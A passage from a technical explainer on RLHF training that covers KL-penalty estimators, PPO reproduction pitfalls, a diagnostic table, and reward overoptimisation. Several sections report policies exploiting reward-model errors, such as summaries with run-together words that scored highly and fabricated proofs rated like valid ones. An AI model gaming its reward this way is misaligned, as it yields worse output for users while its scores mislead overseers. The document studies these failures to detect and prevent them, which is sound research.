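The error made little difference when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. At any given divergence, k3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave about the same reward. They attribute this to the policy staying close to its starting point, where the two directions nearly agree. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was far from it at the start. Here k3 in the loss did little to reduce the reverse divergence, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily.

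Progress was faster still when the gradient for each token also accounted for the log-ratios of later tokens. A token influences the text that follows it, and a penalty calculated token by token in the loss ignores this influence. Putting k1 in the reward includes it, because each token's advantage depends on later rewards.

### Four configurations in a toy model and in language models

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both estimators in both places. They began with a policy that generates sequences of zeros and ones. The probability that the next digit is a one is $\sigma(a + bc)$, where $c$ is the number of ones so far and $a$ and $b$ are the only parameters. The reference policy has the same form with different parameters, so they could calculate the true gradient. In each of 200 trials, they sampled 1,000 sequences and compared the estimated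 gradients with the true one.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with the RLOO algorithm. The policy generated five answers of up to 1,024 tokens to each problem, and a program checked the final result of each. They ran each configuration with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| | Gradient bias with binary sequences | Training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
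| k1 in the reward | Low | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 in the loss | High | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Highest | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | High | Stable, with lower scores |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more robust but also became unstable at β = 1. Runs that stayed stable did about as well as runs with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient is zero on average. Shah and colleagues suspect that the added noise caused the failures.

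The toy model correctly showed which gradients are biased, but the amount of bias and variance didn't predict which runs would fail. k3 in the loss had high bias and variance but trained stably, while k1 in the loss was often unstable even though its variance was relatively low. The toy experiment measured gradients only at fixed parameters, so it could not show how a wrong gradient changes the policy during training. The two-token example suggests that k3 in the loss still pulls the policy towards the reference policy, though by a different measure, while k3 in the reward can push it away. A small model can therefore give some warning of collapse if the experimenter follows the gradient as the policy changes.

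#### How much better is the correct gradient?

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable configurations on five tests, two in mathematics and three in college-level science. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6.2% higher in mathematics and 19.1% higher in science with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in science. These are relative gains, so a 19.1% gain would raise a score of 40 to about 48.

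A further test with Qwen used the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. Both k1 and k3 worked this way, and both did better than k3 in the loss alone. Using k3 in both places gave the best science scores.

The evidence against the two unstable configurations is stronger than the evidence that k1 in the reward works better than k3 in the loss. The same β can restrain the policy by different amounts in the two stable configurations, and in both, a smaller β gave better results. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, no penalty worked best. k3 in the loss might therefore score lower because it restrains the policy more, not because its gradient points in the wrong direction. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal divergence, and found almost no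 difference.

Shah and colleagues also measured the forward divergence and the entropy of the policy during training. The forward divergence was lower with k3 in the loss, and the entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. They concluded that neither measurement explains the difference in scores.

All of these rewards came from checking answers against known solutions. The experiments show how the configurations affect stability and accuracy, but not how well they protect against a reward model that overrates bad answers.

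### When the stable choice changes

The same two configurations remained stable when Shah and colleagues trained on answers from a policy several updates old, as many large systems do. They used a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Training without a penalty was unstable in this setting, so the penalty helped here, unlike in the test with programs.

k3 in the loss has caused trouble in a much larger training effort. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reports that it led to noisy updates and unstable training when the policy gave sampled tokens far less probability than the reference policy did. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference policy gives it 0.1, k3 in the loss multiplies the token's gradient by −99. The correct factor is the log-ratio, −4.6. Such tokens are rare in the policy's answers, but a long run samples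 more of them. DeepSeek trained for thousands of steps, while Shah and colleagues' main comparison lasted 250.

To fix this, DeepSeek multiplied k3 by PPO's probability ratio. The value of k3 on fresh answers stays the same, but the ratio's gradient supplies the missing right-hand sum. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics.

Treating the whole answer as a single action can make k3 fail much sooner. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimators on diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. These models don't provide the usual token probabilities, so the estimators used an approximate log-probability for the whole answer. On Sudoku puzzles, training stagnated at a low reward with k3, collapsed with k1 and was stable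 with k2. The ratio $w$ in k3 grows exponentially with the log-ratio, which adds up over the answer. If an answer's log-probability is 10 nats lower under the policy than under the reference policy, $w$ is about 22,000.

*EMA Policy Gradient* argues that the correct gradient for whole answers is not the best choice. In its search-tool experiments, WARP, an earlier method that penalises the divergence of the whole answer, scored 10.6% on average. GRPO with a token-level penalty scored 31.2%, or 34.8% when the reference policy was a moving average of recent policies, as it is in WARP. *EMA Policy Gradient* attributes the difference to long answers, where a whole-answer penalty penalises each token for the divergence of everything that follows. But the experiments compare complete methods, so other differences may have contributed.

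The same experiments also reduced the need for sampling. The forward penalty scored 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for k3, with the divergence calculated exactly for the 32 most likely tokens at each position and estimated only for the rest. The code has to store only 32 probabilities per position instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. Dropping the estimate for the remaining tokens lowered the score by only 0.1 points.

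## How the parts affect one another in a training run

Each part of RLHF works on the output of another, so a fault in one part often shows up in a different one. An update that is too large raises the KL divergence, which raises the penalty and changes the rewards that PPO uses for its next update. Two reproductions of OpenAI's early work, both led by Shengyi Huang, remain the most detailed public record of such effects. The first, from 2023, reproduced the 2019 sentiment and descriptiveness tasks with GPT-2, and the second, from 2024, reproduced the Reddit summarisation task. Later work mostly examines individual faults.

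### Two versions of one optimiser

In the 2023 reproduction, Huang and colleagues tried to match the learning curves of OpenAI's code. They got that code running on eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs, rented at about $31 an hour, and replaced some training data that OpenAI had lost. They also saved the original run's prompts, answers and rewards to compare the two programs' updates on identical data. The learning curves were nearly identical, but in the logs they found a difference between the two programs' versions of Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes.

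Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Parameters with small and large gradients therefore move by similar amounts. A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by almost zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up early in training. With $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ for the scaled averages, the step is the learning rate times

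$$\text{PyTorch: } \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon / \sqrt{1 - d^{\,t}}}$$

Here $t$ counts the updates and $d$ is the decay rate of the average of squared gradients, usually 0.999. At the first update, the same setting of ε has 32 times as much effect in TensorFlow, which OpenAI used. After 1,000 updates, the factor has fallen to 1.3.

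With ε at 10⁻⁵, a parameter whose first gradient is 0.01 moves by almost the full learning rate in both versions. One whose first gradient is 10⁻⁵ moves by half the learning rate in PyTorch and by 3% of it in TensorFlow. Early in the run, this had a clear effect on the policy:

| | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | Adam rewritten to match TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL per token | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
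| Share of tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy's approximate divergence from the version that generated the batch was about six times as high, and clipping was 4.4 times as frequent. The average change in log-probability was 1.7 times as large, and Huang and colleagues expected the next penalty to grow by the same factor. It probably grows by more, because their figure is an average over answers generated before the update, in which increases and decreases partly cancel. On new answers, the divergence is roughly half the mean squared log-ratio, the quantity in the first row of the table.

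For a 24-token answer, the divergence would be about 0.057 nats instead of 0.009. At β = 0.15, the penalty for either is less than 0.01 points, which is negligible next to scores with a standard deviation of 1. The larger steps are a problem because they continue for hundreds of updates.

The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, performed about equally well with either version of Adam. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion, PyTorch's Adam caused much larger spikes in both KL divergence and score. KL divergence reached 17.5 nats in one sentiment run, although the controller's target was 6. The controller adjusts β too slowly to stop such a spike. Huang and colleagues don't explain why size mattered, but individual gradients may be smaller in a larger network, which would give ε more influence on the step.

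The team failed to reproduce the 2019 summarisation results. The reward rose, but the policy overfitted instead of learning to copy well-chosen sentences. Each attempt took almost four days and cost about $3,000.

### Twelve summarisation runs

The 2024 reproduction succeeded on summarization. Huang and colleagues trained all three sizes of Pythia model with four random seeds each. They used the same learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, without tuning it. During PPO, each policy generated a million summaries in more than eight passes through the 116,722 training posts.

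GPT-3.5 then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones and chose those of the best 6.9B policy nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies did better than the 1.3B model OpenAI had released. The policies wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned models they started from, but they also won more often than those models at equal length.

Two of the four 1B runs ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. Both reached a higher value of the full objective (score minus penalty) than the other two, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. These policies ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

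PPO worked as intended in these runs. The fault was in the reward model, which gave very high scores to a kind of text that people would reject at a glance. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 4.25 points for a divergence of 85 nats and 0.5 points for one of 10 nats. A policy at 85 nats therefore needed an average score more than 3.75 points higher to get a higher total reward than one at 10 nats. That difference is more than twice the standard deviation of the 1B reward models' scores on held-out summaries (1.7).

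The problem was visible in the KL curve even though the objective was improving. Pythia's vocabulary has different tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and in the middle of a sentence the reference policy rarely produces the version without the space. A KL of 85 nats over 53 tokens is 1.6 nats per token, so a typical token was about five times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy.

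Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open implementation, describes the full objective as the ultimate goal, which should keep rising if training works. But this objective would also have kept rising in the two failed runs.

Since each seed had its own fine-tuned model, reward model and policy, the runs don't show whether two of the reward models were worse or two of the policies happened to find an error that all four reward models shared. But a 1B run can succeed. When Hugging Face repeated the PPO stage with one of the published 1B reward models and a new version of the code, GPT-4o mini preferred the resulting summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the fine-tuned model's summaries.

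### The score of an unfinished answer

An answer without an end-of-text marker has no valid score. According to Huang and colleagues, the policy in the original summarisation code always samples a fixed number of tokens. The code then discards everything after the first end marker. If there is no marker, the code probably assigns a score of −1, as the 2019 code did for texts without a full stop or line break in the right place.

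Giving unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1 can encourage them at the start of training. For one Reddit post, a 6.9B reward model gave the human-written summary −1.7 and the summary by a 1B fine-tuned model −3.4, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher than either. After PPO, the 1B policy's summary of the same post scored 2.9, almost 4 points more than an unfinished one, so the rule then strongly discouraged leaving that summary unfinished.

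Hugging Face's version subtracts a fixed amount from the score instead of replacing it. This always lowers the score, which is usually already negative when the end marker is missing.

The rule can also make a mistake in supervised fine-tuning look like a failure of PPO. Suppose the model never learned to stop because the fine-tuning code treated the end marker as padding. Every answer then scores −1, so the KL penalty is the only signal PPO can learn from, and the score curve stays flat. Changing PPO's settings won't help, but counting the end markers in each batch will show the cause.

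Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends using the end marker as padding when generating answers. With this setting, code that looks for the first padding token and steps back by one reads the reward model's score one token too early. In Huang and colleagues' example, a summary with a score of 0.65 would get a reward of 0.24, the output at the final question mark.

### Where the value model starts

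The 2019 code set the value model's output layer to zeros, so its first predictions were all zero. For summaries, Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI's later code and initialized the value model as a copy of the reward model, which they say can greatly improve the policy's first gradients. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, an earlier open reproduction with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, initialized the value model from the fine-tuned model instead.

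Initialising the value model as a copy of the reward model causes problems when answers are long, because the reward model's outputs before the end marker are not predictions of the final score. They tend to start low and rise as the answer nears completion. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traced a failure in mathematical reasoning to this pattern. The policy's answers became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell. A program checked the final results, so the reward did not favour short answers.

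The pattern distorts the advantages even when no token is better than any other. Suppose every 50-token answer earns a reward of 0, but the value model predicts −5 before the first token and its predictions rise evenly to −0.1 before the last. Each token then seems to raise the expected reward by 0.1. With λ = 0.95, these increases add up to an advantage of 1.85 for the first token but only 0.10 for the last. PPO code usually subtracts the average advantage, which makes the last tokens' advantages negative. The policy then learns to favour early tokens over late ones, which, according to Yuan and colleagues, leads to shorter answers.

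To solve this, they first trained the value model on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions were accurate. They also set λ to 1 for the value model's targets, so that the final reward reached early tokens at full strength, and kept a lower λ for the policy. With both changes, the score on problems from a US mathematics competition rose from 5.6 to 49.0. A later training method, *VAPO* (2025), also uses both changes.

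This is consistent with the experience with Reddit summaries, where answers had at most 53 tokens and the same model produced the rewards and the initial value predictions. A small run on short answers shows little sign of the problem.

### Probabilities that should match

Before the first update on a batch, every probability ratio in PPO should be 1. Several settings can prevent this.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, so the same network can give a token different probabilities on each pass. If a token's log-probability is −2.0 in one pass and −2.3 in the next, the ratio is 0.74. This is below the clipping limit of 0.8, so if the token has a negative advantage, PPO's clipping removes its gradient before the policy has even been updated. Dropout makes the KL penalty unreliable for the same reason. Both of Huang's teams therefore turned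 it off.

Temperature controls how random sampling is. With two possible tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the probability of the likelier one from 0.80 to 0.88. The training code must apply the same temperature, or its probabilities will differ from those the sampler used. When Huang and colleagues left this step out in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

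Hugging Face warns that a minimum answer length can turn the KL penalty into a source of reward. Suppose the sampler can't choose the end marker during the first 30 tokens, and the policy learns to give that marker a probability of 0.9 at each of those positions. The text doesn't change, but the recorded probability of every other token falls to about a tenth of its previous value. Each log-ratio to the reference policy is then about −2.3. At β = 0.05, the policy gains 0.12 points per token, or about 3.5 points in total. This error appears in the logs as a negative KL divergence. Sampling only from the few most likely tokens can have a similar effect.

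In large systems, the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer usually comes from using separate programs to generate answers and to train. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced this with small models. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. Its accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% when the sampler and the trainer agreed closely. When the sampler used 8-bit numbers to save memory, accuracy with the plain policy gradient reached only 26.4%. When the sampler kept its initial parameters throughout, accuracy fell to 0.2%.

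The effect of the 8-bit numbers stayed roughly constant during training, but the effect of the outdated parameters grew. Each biased update moved the policy further from the sampler, which made the next update more biased. PPO's clipping did not help, because the code measured each ratio from the policy just before the batch, although a much older policy had generated the answers. Accuracy fell to zero. Weighting the tokens by the correct ratio and removing a remaining bias raised it to 32.0%.

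Longer runs suggest that the size of the updates affects the mismatch between the programs even when they share the same parameters. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), the mismatch grew sharply at about step 300 of training on mathematics, just as accuracy collapsed. Smaller updates kept the mismatch low.

### How whitening changes the length of answers

Whitening rescales a batch of numbers to a standard deviation of 1. PPO code normally whitens the advantages and subtracts their average, so that the size of the updates doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The 2019 code also whitened the rewards of individual tokens before it computed the advantages. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiment, this extra step led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but summaries of equal length did about equally well with and without it.

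They don't explain the effect, but the formula suggests a cause. The code subtracts the average reward μ, divides by the standard deviation σ and then adds μ back:

$$r' = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu$$

Most tokens have a reward close to zero, because the score comes only at the end. After whitening, a reward of zero becomes μ(1 − 1/σ). This is negative if the average score is positive and σ is below 1, so each additional token lowers the total reward.

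A batch might contain two summaries, of 30 and 50 tokens, each with a score of 2 and no KL penalty. Then μ is 0.05, σ is 0.31 and each token lowers a summary's total whitened reward by 0.11. The totals are 3.10 for the shorter summary and 0.90 for the longer one. If both scores were −2, the totals would be −3.10 and −0.90, so the longer summary would have the higher reward. Whitening, which is meant only to rescale the rewards, therefore favours short answers when scores are high and long ones when they are low.

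Win rates in the summarisation runs rose with length, which makes them harder to interpret as a measure of quality. Either GPT-3.5 prefers longer summaries or longer ones are better. The reward model can also favour longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tried several ways to stop PPO from making answers longer, including a stronger KL penalty. Answers still became longer than the fine-tuned model's every time, and penalising length often kept the reward from rising at all.

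### A sign error that left the text fluent

During their 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually produce incoherent text, they write, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The policy learned to produce text with negative sentiment, while the penalty still kept it close to natural language.

The description makes sense if the two reversals were nested. Reversing the whole reward turns the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the reference policy, which leads to gibberish. Reversing the penalty's own sign as well makes it a penalty again. The run then maximises

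$$-\,\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the earlier example with four answers and β = 1, the best policy for this objective outputs A, the lowest-scoring answer, 79% of the time and the degenerate text D only 0.03% of the time. Its KL divergence is 0.20 nats, lower than the 0.60 of the correct policy, so the problem would not be visible in the KL curve.

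In one training run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so accurate labels and an accurate reward model made the outcome worse. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low. The reward model learned this, and the policy, now rewarded for low-rated text, soon wrote only explicit continuations, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop a run, just as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

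Sign conventions for the logged penalty still vary. Hugging Face currently describes the penalty as a positive amount to subtract from the score, while its older page *Logging* describes it as already negative.

### Reading the curves

The score and the training loss can both look good while the policy gets worse. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a run with a 7-billion-parameter model in which the loss converged and the score rose, but human and GPT-4 evaluations did not improve accordingly. Three other measurements showed the collapse: the KL divergence rose, the answers grew longer, and their perplexity fell, meaning the text had become more predictable. The distribution of scores also developed a long tail of high values.

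No single KL value separates good runs from bad ones. Hugging Face recommends staying between 0 and 10 nats, but 10 nats is a large change for a 24-token continuation and a small one for a 1,000-token answer. In *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a method that assigns credit to individual sentences reached a higher KL divergence than its alternatives without becoming unstable. *S2T-RLHF* also notes that failures often come early in training, so the first few hundred updates are the most important to monitor.

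A falling score on an automatic test can also be harmless. In the GPT-J reproduction, the score for overlap with human-written summaries fell as the reward rose. OpenAI had seen the same trend in a model whose summaries people preferred.

The table below lists patterns that follow from the faults described above. It assumes the log records the reward model's score before any whitening or change of sign. Several causes can produce the same curve, so each row includes a check.

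| Score | KL divergence | Answer length | Clipping and ratios | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, then levels off | Rises slowly, then holds | Changes little | Ratios near 1, few tokens clipped | Training is working so far | Have an outside judge compare answers of equal length |
| Keeps rising, as does the full objective | Climbs to several times that of other runs | Often grows | May look normal | The policy is exploiting an error in the reward model | Read the highest-scoring answers and score them with a second reward model |
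| Spikes early | Spikes early | Varies | Clipping is several times as frequent as in a working run | Updates are too large | Compare the first updates with a working run, including the optimiser's ε |
| Flat at the fixed score for unfinished answers | Near zero | Always at the limit | Almost no clipping | The fine-tuned model never learned to stop | Count end markers and check how fine-tuning handled padding |
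| Flat | Exactly zero | Unchanged | Every ratio stays at 1 | No gradient reaches the policy, a fault that *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* warns of in small models | Compare the parameters before and after an update |
| Flat, while the full objective rises | Negative | Often at the minimum | Varies | The sampler and the training code use different probabilities | Remove the minimum length and sample from the whole vocabulary |
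| Noisy or falling | Unreliable | Varies | Ratios differ from 1 before the first update | Dropout, the wrong temperature or a mismatched sampler | Recompute the batch's probabilities before training on it |
| Falls soon after the start | Varies | Drops sharply | Varies | The value model started as a copy of the reward model, and answers are long | Plot the average advantage at each token position |
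| Rises | Rises moderately | Grows steadily | Normal | The reward model favours length | Compare scores and win rates at equal length |
| Stalls or falls, while β keeps rising | Well above the target | Varies | Varies | The controller reacted too late | Restart from an earlier checkpoint with a higher initial β |
| Falls steadily | Normal | Normal | Normal | The reward has the wrong sign | Follow one good and one bad answer through the code by hand |

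## When the score rises and quality falls

A policy can raise the reward model's score while its answers get worse. This is overoptimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Most later work on the subject builds on a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

### An experiment with a gold score

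In the main runs, Gao and colleagues trained each of the smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons. They then optimised the policy against the proxy with either PPO or best-of-n sampling. Only one set of PPO runs used a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

The average proxy score kept rising with more optimisation, while the average gold score rose and then fell. Scores on single prompts are much less orderly. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", scored with a proxy of 12 million parameters. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole,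 and its gold score was 0.55.

### Two fitted curves

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n from the starting policy, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. α describes the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

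The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A plot in the paper labels the peak scores α/(2β), which is the distance.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is βd.

The constants in this table are invented to show how the formulas behave:

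| Method | α | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak gold score | KL where the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 0.80 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.00 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.15 | 7.4 | 55 | 1.11 | 403 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.12 | 15.6 | 245 | 1.88 | 1,808 |

Lowering β by 20% moves the best-of-n peak from 4 to 6 nats, but moves the reinforcement learning peak from 55 to 245 nats. The reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in the fit causes a large error in the predicted stopping point. In the actual runs, the same α fit the reinforcement learning results for every proxy size, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

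KL divergence is also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same gain. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, whereas under PPO without a penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher.

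### The data threshold and the KL penalty

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance, and more passes over the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 brought it to 0.655. The gold score after optimisation followed the same pattern, so the reward models were limited by the number of distinct comparisons rather than the number of training steps.

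Above the threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Larger proxies improved faster but didn't cross the threshold much earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to the setup.

The runs with a KL penalty used a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. It also made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping the run early. This is unsurprising because the formula for the optimal policy doesn't use the gold reward.

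Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's drift from its starting point. The researchers don't know why this slowing seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

### Selecting for noise

One possible cause of overoptimisation is random error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. Answers with high proxy scores are then partly good and partly lucky. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score s is

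$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With both averages at zero, a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the fraction is 2/3. An answer with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected gold reward of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold reward of 4. The gold reward still rises, although the gap between it and the proxy score grows. Variances are positive, so the fraction is too, and normally distributed noise can't make the expected gold reward fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls.

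For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the conclusion doesn't require normal distributions. When the score is quality plus noise, the exponential in the formula for that policy splits into a factor for quality and a factor for noise. If the noise is independent of quality, the noise factor has the same average at every level of quality and cancels out. Lowering the penalty coefficient then only moves probability towards better answers. The argument fails if the noise depends on quality, or if the exponential of the noise has no finite average.

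### Answers unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy writes answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model can learn to reward length without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more text doesn't improve them. The misjudged answer D in the earlier four-answer example is an extreme case.

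Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide direct evidence for this explanation in *Helping or Herding?*. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each. On held-out Reddit comparisons, the accuracy of the 25 reward models of each size had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

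Reward models from different pretraining runs stopped agreeing once one of them selected the answers. The others scored those answers much lower than the selecting model did. Two such models picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, their rankings of the policy's answers grew less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The comparisons evidently determine how a reward model scores familiar answers, but its scores for unfamiliar ones depend largely on chance.

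A reward model is also a lossy compression of what people want, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. Equal scores don't train the policy toward the valid proof when the fabricated one is easier to produce.

### Rare but extreme errors

If independent noise is occasionally very large, it can still undo the gains from best-of-n or any other method that picks only the top scores. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores answers exactly right, except that it adds 10 points to one in 1,000, regardless of quality.

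| Lowest score accepted | Average quality of accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.00 |

Among answers that score at least 4, the lucky ones outnumber the good ones by about 30 to 1, so the average quality is almost back to its starting level. It doesn't fall lower because these errors are equally common among good and bad answers. The gold score can fall below its starting level only if the errors favour bad answers.

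Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that extreme errors can also make the KL penalty ineffective. This happens when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size increases. Some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence from the starting policy, while giving answers that are no better.

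To construct such a policy, they take the answers that score above a high threshold t and raise their total probability to 10/t. This adds at least 10 points to the average score. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, or e^−t, which is not:

| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
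| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Gaining the same 10 points takes less KL divergence as the threshold rises with the heavy tail, but always about 10 nats with the exponential tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

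Their theorems show that some bad policies score high on the objective, but not that training will find them. The construction also fails if the reward has an upper limit.

#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia-based model (1.4 billion parameters) and Starling (7 billion). The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were close to a normal distribution, and so were Starling's scores for 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model. Starling's results on random sequences were ambiguous.

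Because random samples seldom include extremes, the researchers also searched for sequences that the Starling reward model overrates. If a policy gave the best one they found in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would rise by 13.35 nats and its average score by less than 0.03. This is strong evidence against heavy tails in the region they searched, though there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

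A reward model with light-tailed errors is guaranteed to be safe only if those errors are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

They give an example in which quality again has a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 for answers within one point of average quality, and is zero for all others. The reward model is right on average at every level of quality, and no tail is heavy. But the average quality is 0.74 among answers that score at least 1, and only 0.32 among those that score at least 4, because mediocre answers with lucky errors crowd out the excellent ones. (Kwa and colleagues say that quality returns to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, but either way it stops far short of growing without limit.)

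#### A stricter penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made the proxy's scores heavy-tailed. The gold reward rose and then fell despite a KL penalty. A penalty based on the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability, kept the proxy and gold scores closer together. In the heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 11.5 nats at the first threshold and 18.4 at the second, so the penalty for the trick grows instead of shrinking.

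Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use "heavy tail" in a quite different sense in *Best-of-Tails*. They study scores with an upper limit, and call the tail heavy when many answers score close to that limit. They estimate how heavy the tail is for each prompt and select more cautiously when it is heavier, which did better than a fixed rule across a range of models. Because they define the term differently, their result doesn't contradict the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured.

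### The same curve without a reward model

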